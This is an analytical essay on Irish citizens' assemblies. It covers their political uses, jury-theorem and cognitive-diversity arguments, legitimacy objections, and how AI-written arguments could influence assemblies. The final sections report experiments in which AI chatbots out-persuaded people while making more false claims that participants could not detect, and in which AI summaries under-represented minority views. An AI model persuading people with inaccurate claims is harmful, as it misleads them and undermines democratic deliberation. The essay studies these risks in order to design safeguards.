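Defenders reply that assemblies can be useful without starting a reform. David Farrell told The Irish Times that the Assembly had shown politicians how liberal the public had become. According to the same article, the Assembly emboldened the parliamentary committee. Elkink and colleagues think the politicians' presence at the Convention is a large part of why no party tried to use same-sex marriage against the others.

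Unlike the polls, the Assembly could show politicians what people might accept after hearing the objections. It also gave them political cover, because they could present a controversial proposal as something ordinary citizens had recommended.

Saintraint and Suiter interviewed 13 politicians and four assembly organisers in 2023 to find out why parties use citizens' assemblies. One reason was that assemblies help parties form governments. In 2016 the promise of an assembly helped Fine Gael secure the support it needed from Katherine Zappone, an independent who had campaigned to repeal the abortion ban. A later assembly on biodiversity let Fine Gael and its rival Fianna Fáil acknowledge the Green Party's concerns without committing to particular policies.

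The interviewees also regarded assemblies as advisory. They thought the unelected members had no democratic authority of their own and that politicians should decide what to do with the results. Saintraint and Suiter describe how this allows politicians to support the recommendations they like with the assembly's prestige and dismiss the others. Some politicians from smaller parties preferred not to send their most important policies to an assembly, in case it delayed them.

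Ten of the 13 politicians belonged to parties then in government, and the sample depended on who agreed to talk. People are also unlikely to describe their own motives as cynical. Interviewees who spoke of using assemblies to deflect anger from loyal voters said that other parties did it. Still, their accounts fit the record of the 28 recommendations, since politicians who mainly want help with subjects that divide them have little reason to act on recommendations on other subjects.

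### Giving an assembly's reasons to other voters

An assembly might also help voters directly. Doyle and Walsh cite research by Johan Elkink and others, which found that people who knew about the Assembly were more likely to vote for change in 2018. But those people may also have followed politics more closely than other voters and differed from them in other ways, so the finding does not show that the Assembly influenced their votes.

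Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, in *Scaling up Deliberation*, ran an experiment to get closer to the cause. In the two weeks before the blasphemy referendum of October 2018, they surveyed 776 people online. Everyone read the official proposal, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- 184 people read nothing more.
- 200 read about the Convention and five of its "key findings", which were mostly facts about the law.
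- 188 read about the Convention and the arguments for and against removing the offence.
- 204 read about the Convention, the findings and the arguments.

The researchers then asked whether six factual statements were true. People who had read the findings did better than the first group on three of the six. Adding the arguments did not help, and people who had read them did worse on four of the statements than those who had read only the findings. Suiter and colleagues suggest that the opposing arguments may have confused people.

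This is a modest result. Most of the statements closely followed the findings, so people who had just read the findings had a large advantage over those who saw only the arguments and had never read some of the facts. The survey did not test whether anyone remembered the information on polling day.

The researchers also asked how much compassion and sympathy people felt when thinking about how blasphemy might affect "people whose lives are very different from your own". Only those who had read both the findings and the arguments reported significantly more. The paper calls this empathy for the other side of the debate, although the question did not mention the other side. A religious person could have been thinking of an atheist or of a believer in another country.

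Some theorists object to voters simply deferring to an assembly. Giving voters its reasons seems a good way to avoid this, but someone has to summarise those reasons. The researchers wrote the one-page summary themselves and sent it to 15 former Convention members. Thirteen replied, and all of them approved it, even though it misreported the Convention's vote. It told readers that 61% of the Convention had supported removing the offence. In fact, 61% had voted against keeping the offence as it was, and only 38% had wanted to remove it altogether, as the referendum proposed. The error was significant for a voter who wanted to know what the Convention thought of the proposal.

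### Assemblies in 2025 and 2026

Irish governments have become less keen on assemblies. The coalition that took office in 2020 promised four. The Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024) records that three had finished by May 2024, while the one on education had not begun. McGuire's student newspaper article, *How Ireland Fell Out of Love with Citizens' Assemblies*, notes that the current government's programme mentions no new assembly or referendum. In August 2026 the official website still listed six assemblies since 2012, the latest on drug use.

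That assembly's report was due to go to a parliamentary committee in 2024. In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Is decriminalisation of drug possession on the way?* treated the main legal question as still open.

Politicians have continued to propose new assemblies. In June 2026 parliament's committee on artificial intelligence recommended one on how Ireland should handle the technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, introduced a bill that would have set up an assembly on uniting Ireland with Northern Ireland. The government opposed the bill, saying it could not impose artificial deadlines on the process, and parliament voted the bill down.

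Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Féin Propose Setting Up A Citizens Assembly on Irish Unity* (2026) quotes the journalist Ronan McGreevy, who wrote in 2019 that an assembly should not start with its outcome already decided. An assembly that could only discuss how to achieve unity would have this problem, and anyone who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom would have little reason to attend.

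In October the prime minister, Micheál Martin, said it was damaging to claim that an assembly and a government policy paper would deliver unity. Later that month he announced plans for a different kind of body. IrishCentral's *Irish unity* reports that it would examine three possible futures for the island, including Northern Ireland's continued link with Britain. It would answer to Martin's department and rely on academics, other experts and civil servants.

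## What an assembly's moral judgement is evidence of

Some people take an assembly's vote as evidence of what is morally right, some as an estimate of what the whole public would think if it knew more, and some as a reason for everyone else to accept a change in the law. A vote can be one of these without being the others, because a well-informed public might still favour something wrong, and people often have good reason to accept a decision they think is mistaken.

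| What people take the vote to show | What has to be true | Irish findings that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| What is morally right | A right answer exists, members are more likely than not to find it, and they do not all make the same mistake | Members heard the same witnesses and spent five weekends together |
| What an informed public would think | Members resemble the public, the evidence is fair, and members respond to it and not to social pressure | Few opponents of change joined, and no control group existed |
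| That others can accept the change as legitimate | People who took no part have good reason to respect the process | Members were unelected, but voters had the last word |

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities to find the truth comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes on two answers, one of which is correct. The number of members, *n*, is odd. Each has the same chance, *p*, of choosing the correct answer, this chance is above one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that the majority is right is

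P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

As the group grows, the probability P that the majority is right rises towards 1. If 99 members are each right 55% of the time, at least 50 of them will be right about 84% of the time. With 999 members, the majority will be right over 99.9% of the time.

This is implausibly good, and the usual reason is that the independence assumption is false. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake if they relied on the same evidence (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

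Suppose there is a 30% chance that all 99 members hear a misleading argument that lowers each one's chance of being right from 55% to 45%. The majority is right only about 16% of the time when they hear it and about 84% of the time when they don't, so overall it is right 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 16% of the time, or about 64%. Adding members hardly helps, because 999 of them would be right just under 70% of the time, and no larger group could exceed 70%. The encyclopedia entry describes a revised theorem with the same kind of limit, in which a very large group is right when the shared evidence points the right way, and half the time when it points neither way.

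An organiser with a limited budget could try to improve either the members' judgement or the evidence they hear. If better preparation raised each member's chance of being right from 55% to 60% when nobody misled them, the majority would be right about 73% of the time instead of 64%. Halving the risk of the misleading argument, from 30% to 15%, would raise that figure to about 74% even if each member's chance stayed at 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the sources of the witnesses' views matter so much. If several witnesses relied on the same flawed study or the same AI system, they could mislead the whole assembly.

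Discussion spreads members' knowledge, which should make each of them more competent, but it also spreads their mistakes. The encyclopedia entry conjectures that the gain is usually larger than the harm. That may well be true for factual questions, such as at what stage of pregnancy a foetus can survive outside the womb, because a member who has read the briefing paper can correct one who is wrong.

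### Whether people are better than chance at ethics

Condorcet's jury theorem depends on the assumption that members are right more than half the time. If they are right only 45% of the time, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong than the majority in a smaller one. Nobody can test this assumption for moral judgements. A hospital can work out how often each doctor is right by comparing diagnoses with later test results, but there is no equivalent check on judgements about the moral status of a foetus.

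People can do worse than a coin toss on moral questions. Someone who knew nothing and had no leanings would be right half the time by luck, but few people have no leanings, and a prejudice that most of them share will push them the same way. Irish voters put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution in 1983 and took it out in 2018. If the right answer was the same in both years, one of those majorities was wrong. This makes it hard to assume that voters are usually right about ethics, though it doesn't prove that they are usually wrong.

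Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, use the theorem to infer how often voters are right from the size of the majority. If 60% of a large electorate votes for an option, and the theorem's assumptions hold, then the average voter was right either about 60% of the time or about 40% of the time, and one has to decide which is more believable. By the same reasoning, the Assembly's 64% vote for abortion without restriction as to reasons implies that the average member was right about 64% or about 36% of the time, give or take ten points because the group was so small. A supporter of abortion will find the first figure more believable and an opponent the second, so the vote gives neither of them a reason to switch.

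Goodin and Estlund note that people who generally trust their fellow citizens will find a large majority more convincing than a narrow one. But they also think a very large majority can be a bad sign. Their example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which passed the US Senate with about 98% of the vote and led to deeper American involvement in Vietnam. Senators are unlikely to be right 98% of the time about anything, and it is more likely that they had all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. The broad wording of Ballot 1 offers a less worrying explanation for the Assembly's 87% vote against keeping the abortion clause in full.

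According to the encyclopedia entry, the theorem requires only a standard of correctness that exists before the group decides, and a society's own settled norms could supply one. That is less than some critics assume when they reject the whole approach because they doubt that moral questions have correct answers. If those norms are the standard, though, the Assembly's vote was evidence about what Irish norms implied in 2017, and most people mean much more than that by "morally right".

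In practice, members may have been answering different questions. One wanted Ireland to follow international best practice, and others gave weight to the abortions that Irish women were already having in Britain. Someone else may have voted only on whether a foetus has a right to life. Condorcet's formula depends on how many people answer a single question correctly, so it doesn't apply if members were answering different ones.

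In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund thinks democracy's claim to be obeyed depends partly on how well it finds good answers, but he sees "fatal obstacles" to basing the case for democracy on Condorcet's jury theorem. That seems right for moral questions, and the theorem is most useful as a warning about shared mistakes.

### Landemore's case for diverse groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, gives a different reason to trust randomly selected citizens, based on what happens in their discussion before they vote. She relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same place. In a mixed group, when one person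 gets stuck, another can usually find a way forward.

The theorem has four conditions. The problem must be hard, and every member must be reasonably good at solving it. Members must get stuck at different points, so that the best solution is the only one nobody can improve on. The group must have more than a handful of members, drawn from a large population. Hong and Page also assume an "oracle", an easy and accurate way to tell how good a proposed solution is.

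Landemore's example is a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where people kept getting mugged. The police parked a car nearby, but the muggers waited until it left. Someone suggested lights, but a technician explained that the high-voltage equipment under the bridge made electric lighting difficult. Someone else suggested solar lamps. The city's accountant said the city couldn't afford them, so another participant proposed asking for federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps for $40,000. As of November 2010, Landemore knew of no further muggings there, though she thought it was too early to judge the long-term effect.

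Everyone in the bridge story wanted fewer muggings, and they could count the muggings afterwards. The Irish debate on abortion had neither a shared goal nor a result that could be counted. The Assembly heard two ethicists who had presumably thought about the foetus for years and still disagreed, so the best answer was clearly not one that everybody would recognise. Landemore acknowledges this limit. She sets differences in values aside, says they would have hindered the discussion about the bridge, and accepts that politics sometimes means choosing between equally legitimate claims.

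She replies that discussion can turn some conflicts into solvable problems. For example, two people in a library disagree about whether to open a window, because one wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught. They settle it by opening a window in the next room. The Assembly found a few solutions of this kind, such as better sex education and equal access to obstetric care, which people on both sides of the abortion debate could support. These might also reduce the number of women who want an abortion, but they don't settle what the law should allow for a woman who still wants one.

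Other critics attack the use of the theorem itself. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when a group chooses between only two options, as the Assembly did on Ballot 1. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes the mathematics. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, accepts that diversity helps with political problems but argues that this alone cannot show that democratic discussion beats every undemocratic alternative.

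Landemore's argument about mixed groups fits the drafting of the Assembly's ballots much better than the voting on them. Members changed one draft to include the pregnant woman's rights and another to include risks to health that were not "serious". The lawyers and obstetricians who had worked on the drafts had missed both points, but most people could see that the additions were improvements once somebody suggested them.

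Landemore prefers plain random selection for a parliament because nobody can foresee which problems it will face over several years. If the problem were known in advance, she writes, it would generally be better to include extra people with unusual perspectives. By her reasoning, organisers should generally add such people to an assembly on abortion, because its problem is known from the start. She means people with unusual ways of thinking, not unusual opinions, but an assembly with so few opponents of abortion probably lacked some ways of thinking too.

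### What the public would think if it were informed

Fishkin claims that deliberative polls estimate what everyone would think under good conditions, which avoids the question of moral truth. If we read the Assembly's votes this way, the shortage of opponents is the most serious problem. Correcting for it would still leave a large majority against keeping the Eighth Amendment as it stood, so that result probably reflects what an informed Irish public would have thought. The same correction could have reduced the 64% for abortion without restriction to about half of the votes, so that figure is a much less reliable estimate.

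The other threat comes from the conditions themselves. Critics suspect that organised discussion has a built-in liberal bias, so the public would not reach the same views as the participants if it learned about the subject in another way. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) found some evidence that participants in deliberative polls tended to move towards more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. However, their sample was small and left out questions on which opinion hadn't changed, so it can't show how often discussion has no such effect.

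Sanders's *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* has the advantage of a control group. Over three days before the European elections of June 2009, a sample of EU citizens discussed immigration, climate change and the EU. Compared with the controls, they became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate and more favourable to the EU. A critic might say that people who accept an invitation to a European event and spend three days talking with other Europeans could be expected to like the EU more afterwards. The explanations Sanders tested included sampling bias, pressure to conform, gains in knowledge and the quality of the discussion. The article's subtitle, "Five Mechanisms in Search of an Explanation", suggests that it is hard to choose between them.

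The rival explanation is that participants learned facts that changed their views. If people overestimate how many immigrants commit crimes, for instance, accurate figures will make them more liberal without any pressure from the group. Gastil and colleagues found the strongest shifts on empirical statements, where information should have the most effect. Several Assembly members' argument about travel to Britain also fits this explanation, since it could change someone's view of the law without changing their view of the foetus.

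But learning and bias can occur together. Organisers can choose true facts that mostly help one side, and members who absorb them will be both better informed and pushed towards that side. The Irish data can't separate the two. Members who said they knew less about abortion didn't change their answers more than the others did. This counts slightly against the idea that learning drove the change, though people are poor judges of how much they know. The rightward shift on the economy in Dallas is better evidence that discussion doesn't move people in a liberal direction on every subject.

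A direct test would be to give similar groups different briefings, each written by one side and checked for accuracy by the other. If both groups moved in a liberal direction, critics would find it hard to attribute the shift to the choice of facts. If each group moved towards the side that wrote its briefing, the idea of a single informed opinion would be hard to defend, because a group's opinion would depend on who wrote its briefing.

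### Lafont's objection and the replies to it

An assembly could be wrong about morality and a poor guide to public opinion, and still be a fair way to reach a decision that people can live with. Researchers can measure whether people do accept such decisions. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, found that citizens saw a decision as fairer, and were readier to accept one they disliked, if a mini-public had been involved. The benefit was largely limited to cases in which politicians followed the mini-public's advice. A final decision by referendum instead of parliament raised perceived legitimacy considerably. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites another study in which ignoring the advice left people less satisfied than if no mini-public had met. That result should concern Irish governments, which let most of their assemblies' recommendations lapse.

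Whether people ought to accept the result is a different question. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that in a democracy, citizens should be able to see the laws they live under as justified to them. If an assembly shapes the law, everyone else has to defer to people they didn't choose and can't vote out. They also can't assume that the members think as they do, because although members may have started out typical of the public, the process is meant to change their minds, and the rest of the public hasn't been through it. Lafont calls this "blind deference". The abstract of her 2015 article, reprinted in the blog post *Lafont* (2020), concludes that using mini-publics widely to shape policy would reduce the legitimacy of the system as a whole.

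Lafont (2017) thinks that sending the recommendation to a referendum creates another problem. If voters haven't followed the assembly's work, they will vote based on the same uninformed opinions that the assembly was supposed to improve on. The assembly is therefore of little use unless the public defers to its decision.

Defenders reply that we all constantly defer to others, including doctors and courts, and that deference isn't blind if we have reasons for it and can withdraw it. A voter who knew how the Assembly worked, and had read why members voted as they did, could reasonably give the members' view some weight. Defenders also argue that a government that ignores the informed few will probably end up following polls of people who know little about the question, rather than the views of careful citizens.

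These are good replies to the charge of blindness, but they depend on the public knowing something about the assembly. Lafont would instead use mini-publics to start arguments, and *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* favours uses that help other citizens take part over uses that give the members power. Ireland came fairly close to this on abortion, because the Assembly only advised, a parliamentary committee then debated its advice in public, and voters had about a year to hear the reasons before they decided. The objection has more force against a body whose verdict takes effect directly. It would also have force if politicians treated a vote as settling a moral question and told opponents that the people had already spoken.

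### When a majority judges a minority

A different objection applies even to a perfectly representative and well-informed assembly. Many people believe that some rights should not depend on what most people think, and that heterosexual people should not have been voting on whether gay people could marry. On this view, the Convention was the wrong body to ask, however carefully it listened.

A randomly selected assembly will have few members from a small minority, and most of its members will probably share any prejudice that most of the population holds. If 5% of the population is gay, about three of the Convention's 66 citizens would have been gay on average, and most of the tables discussing same-sex marriage would have had no gay members. Landemore calculates that if a quarter of a population were white supremacists, a random assembly of 50 would have a white supremacist majority only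 0.0038% of the time. But if 60% of a population shared a prejudice, a random assembly of 99 would have a prejudiced majority about 98% of the time.

Organisers can give a minority more seats. Landemore mentions a 2001 Australian deliberative poll on the position of Aboriginal people, who made up less than 3% of the population. The organisers recruited extra Aboriginal participants so there would be enough of them to be heard. This improves the discussion, though the majority still has most of the votes.

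The usual reply is that parliaments and referendums have the same defect. Most members of any parliament are heterosexual, and so were most of the people who voted in May 2015. Courts avoid a popular vote, but judges also decide by majority and usually come from the majority group. The reply is correct, but it shows only that an assembly is no worse than the other bodies that might have decided. It does not show that any of them had the right to decide. Someone who thinks gay couples were always entitled to marry can consistently welcome the result and resent having had to ask for it.

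Lafont thinks mini-publics can help minorities. In passages from her book that appear in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she argues that they are better at including marginalised people, and that a minority could use a mini-public's considered opinion to challenge a majority that has stopped listening. But a minority can do this only when the mini-public agrees with it. If the 2013 vote had gone against same-sex marriage, opponents of same-sex marriage would have gained the same prestige, and the government would have had an excuse to drop the issue.

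The direction of the vote also affects its value as evidence. Goodin and Estlund imagine a racially charged vote in which 90% of voters are white and 90% support one option. They would suspect that people had voted by race rather than by their view of what was right. The same suspicion would apply to a heterosexual majority that voted to keep marriage for itself. It is much weaker for the Convention, because most of its members voted to share a right they already had.

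Abortion fits this pattern less neatly. Women were about half of the Assembly, so they were not a minority, although men still had a say over pregnancies they would never have. Opponents of abortion would add that the group with most at stake was the unborn, who could never have seats. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether a foetus can hold rights, which was the question the members had to judge.

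## Whether an assembly can check arguments supplied by AI

A person who cannot refute an argument may still be right not to act on it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals too. Later he read other cranks, whose theories seemed equally well proven but contradicted each other. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and went back to trusting archaeology professors.

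His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. After someone hears a convincing argument for a claim, the odds that the claim is true are

odds beforehand × (chance of hearing such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing one if it is false).

If skilled advocates can make a false claim sound as convincing as a true one, the fraction in brackets equals 1, and hearing the argument should not change how likely a listener thinks the claim is. Alexander thinks most people should treat strange arguments this way most of the time.

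Chatbots make his problem more common, because anyone can now use one to write a fluent argument for almost any moral position. Suppose an assembly reviews 100 AI-supplied arguments for changing accepted moral rules, and only 10 are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow from them.

| How the assembly responds | Sound arguments it accepts | Unsound arguments it accepts | Share of accepted arguments that are sound |
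|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | None accepted |
| It accepts 80% of both kinds | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| It accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones | 8 | 18 | 31% |

In the second row, outsiders learn nothing from the assembly's approval, because 10% of the arguments are sound both before the review and among those approved. In the third, an approved argument is three times as likely to be sound as one that hasn't been reviewed, yet most approved arguments are still bad. Approval would then be a good reason to examine an argument further, but a poor reason to change the law at once. In Ireland, the months between an assembly's vote and a referendum allow time for further examination.

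### How a group can decline to act on an argument

Irish members could already do collectively what Alexander did alone. They voted in secret, so anyone who found the case for change impressive but suspicious could vote to keep the constitution as it was without explaining why. Ballot 4B left less room for such doubts, because Laffoy excluded members with no opinion from the count. An assembly that reviewed AI-supplied arguments could offer another option, such as "I cannot answer this argument, but I would not act on it yet", which would give politicians more useful information than a plain no.

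A group also has some advantages over one person reading a book. If 99 people read an argument, one of them may have worked in a hospice or a court and know why a premise is false. Organisers could also borrow Alexander's solution by giving members several polished arguments with incompatible conclusions before they hear the one under review. Members who found all of them convincing would learn that finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

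Members would still lack a fallback like Alexander's. He could return to the consensus of archaeologists, but ethicists had no consensus on the moral status of the foetus. Members would have to rely on existing law or their own convictions, and existing law is an arbitrary default. An Irish body that always refused to change the constitution on the strength of an argument would have opposed adding the Eighth Amendment in 1983 and opposed repealing it in 2018.

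An assembly does harm when it refuses to accept a sound argument. If gay couples were always entitled to marry, an assembly that distrusted every unfamiliar moral argument would have made them wait longer. Alexander concedes that although people who never learn to distrust clever arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

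A law student who commented on the repost gave an example on the other side. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law in 1927, when eugenics had many learned defenders. Pierce Butler was the only judge to dissent, and he gave no reasons. Most people would now say he was right, rather than his more brilliant colleagues. The student allowed that Butler may just have been lucky, and one well-known case can't show how often an unexplained refusal is correct.

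### How AI-supplied arguments would reach the members

Nobody needs to put a chatbot on the witness list for an assembly to hear its arguments. An AI-supplied argument is a moral argument that an AI system produced, whoever presents it, and it could arrive by at least four routes:

- A member of the public or a campaign sends it in as a submission.
- An official or an expert uses AI to write or condense a briefing paper.
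- A witness asks a chatbot for the best case and presents the answer as their own.
- A member consults a chatbot at home between meetings.

Public submissions are the easiest way for AI-written arguments to reach members. The Assembly received about 13,000 on abortion and gave members a random sample of 300. If a campaign had added another 13,000, about half of the sample would have come from that campaign. In 2016, a reader could spot a campaign by its repeated phrases, but a chatbot can word each letter differently. Officials might also use AI to summarise the submissions, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which draws on a representative sample of Americans, reports that AI-written summaries of public opinions tend to under-represent minority positions. In an assembly that already had few opponents of abortion, such a summary could have left members with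 even less of the case against it.

Organisers are also considering AI for briefings. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that turn dense information packs into podcasts and videos, and tools that filter members' questions and rank them for the experts to answer. In Finland, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues studied AI as an aid to writing an assembly's own statements of facts and arguments (*Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*). These tools could save a lot of work, but a filter that drops a sceptical question affects what members learn as much as a biased witness would, and members are less likely to notice.

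AI arguments are harder to detect when they reach an assembly through its witnesses. An ethicist who prepares with a chatbot may understand and endorse every word it produces, and then the origin of the words hardly matters. But several witnesses might use the same system, and even two on opposite sides could then overlook the same objection.

Organisers have the least control over members' private use of chatbots. The Assembly's penalty for lobbying members can't prevent this, because the member starts the conversation. *LSE uuring*, by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarises an academic article which argues that people who use chatbots to understand politics will find it harder to tell which opinions are their own. A member might also repeat a chatbot's output in discussion without saying where it came from. DemocracyNext, which published the paper by Chwalisz and colleagues, describes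 AI drafting a polished statement that a participant presents as their own.

The Irish surveys suggest one way to look for private influence on members. In 2017, members' average opinion on abortion changed during the assembly's weekend meetings but not in the weeks between them. If members of a future assembly changed their minds mostly between meetings, the organisers would have reason to ask what they had been reading at home.

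### What the persuasion experiments measured

The strongest evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

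To find good human opponents, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best. They also hired professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
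|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity gave about 7p more.

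The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the experiments, conditions with more claims were more persuasive. This is consistent with the idea that people were persuaded by facts, but the limit changed length, speed and content together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

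Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. It also worked better than telling the model to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

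Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. But participants could not tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, their feeling that a partner had lied or invented things had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

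Some studies have found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot was no more persuasive on three policies than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and on one measure the advertisement did slightly better. That study used an older model and compared it with a professional video rather than a stranger typing, so the two results can both be right.

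Views on policy also differ from moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one programmed to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered their earlier answers.

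In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues tried to connect this change to real policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards moral rules, and people with a stronger leaning were less supportive of new laws on abortion, assisted dying and most of the other subjects. This indirect link is weaker evidence than showing that people who had talked to the chatbot opposed abortion more than people who hadn't, because people who lean towards rules may differ in other ways.

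Two smaller studies found similar shifts in moral judgement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people became stricter or more lenient about moral scenarios after short chats, depending on the chatbot's instructions, and did not notice that it was trying to persuade them. The effect was larger two weeks later, a surprising result that needs repeating with more people. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that, after reading an AI's counterarguments, about a third of participants reversed their judgement on whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

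### From one conversation to several weekends

These experiments are good evidence about how AI affects one person over 15 minutes, but much weaker evidence about how it affects an assembly, partly because some features of an assembly should reduce the AI's influence and others could increase it.

AI-supplied arguments should be less persuasive in an assembly than in conversation, because most would reach members as documents or speeches. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The message must therefore have moved opinion by about seven points, which is still a lot for 200 words. But assembly members would also hear the other side, which the participants did not.

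The persuasive effect should also fade with time. In the 2025 experiments, about 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the newer experiments, who had taken part a median of ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An argument that Irish members heard in November might therefore have lost most of its effect by the vote in April, but one they heard on the last Saturday would not have.

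On the other hand, members would hear the same argument repeatedly, in the briefing, from a witness and from the person next to them. Nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations with a persuasive AI over several weeks. Members would also see each other change their minds. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants listened to an argument alongside an artificial companion, and their attitudes changed more when the companion accepted the argument partway through than when it kept resisting it. A respected member who was persuaded in front of seven others might have a larger effect, though a member who spotted the flaw might have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of groups that use AI, notes that researchers know very little about how AI influences people in groups.

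Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot separately can't be scaled up to predict an assembly's vote, in either direction. The people in them hear somewhat different cases, so their mistakes may partly cancel out. Members of an assembly all hear the same case, and a mistake they share does not shrink as the group grows.

### Which of the Irish safeguards would still work

Opposed witnesses should help members check an AI-supplied argument about as much as a human one, provided that the witnesses don't share a source. The Assembly paired ethicists, which guaranteed each side a committed advocate. If an organiser asked one AI system to write both cases, whoever trained the system would have influenced both. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could bias public arguments by deciding which positions their models will defend. It would be safer to let each side choose its own system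 and its own human editor, with equal word limits so that neither could win by writing more.

Hearing the other side from a machine seems to affect people's opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted a chatbot that opposed their opinion less than the other chatbots in the study, but they changed their opinions more after talking to it. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of two opposing AI advocates addressing the same audience, so it is unclear whether their effects would cancel out or leave people confused.

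Cross-examination may be the safeguard that AI weakens most. It works on human witnesses partly because they can run out of answers. A chatbot never does, and in the experiment its advantage over people came from fast, long replies. Letting members question a persuasive AI directly would therefore give it the conditions in which it persuades best. Organisers could instead require a human sponsor to defend the argument in person, without a screen. If the sponsor couldn't explain why one step followed from another, members would have reason to doubt the argument, or at least the sponsor's understanding of it. If organisers want the AI to answer, they could impose the experiment's limits of about 50 words per reply and a pause of a minute and a half before each.

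Questioning alone would also miss most of the false claims, because participants were bad at noticing them. Somebody would have to check the facts separately and report back before the vote, a step the abortion programme lacked.

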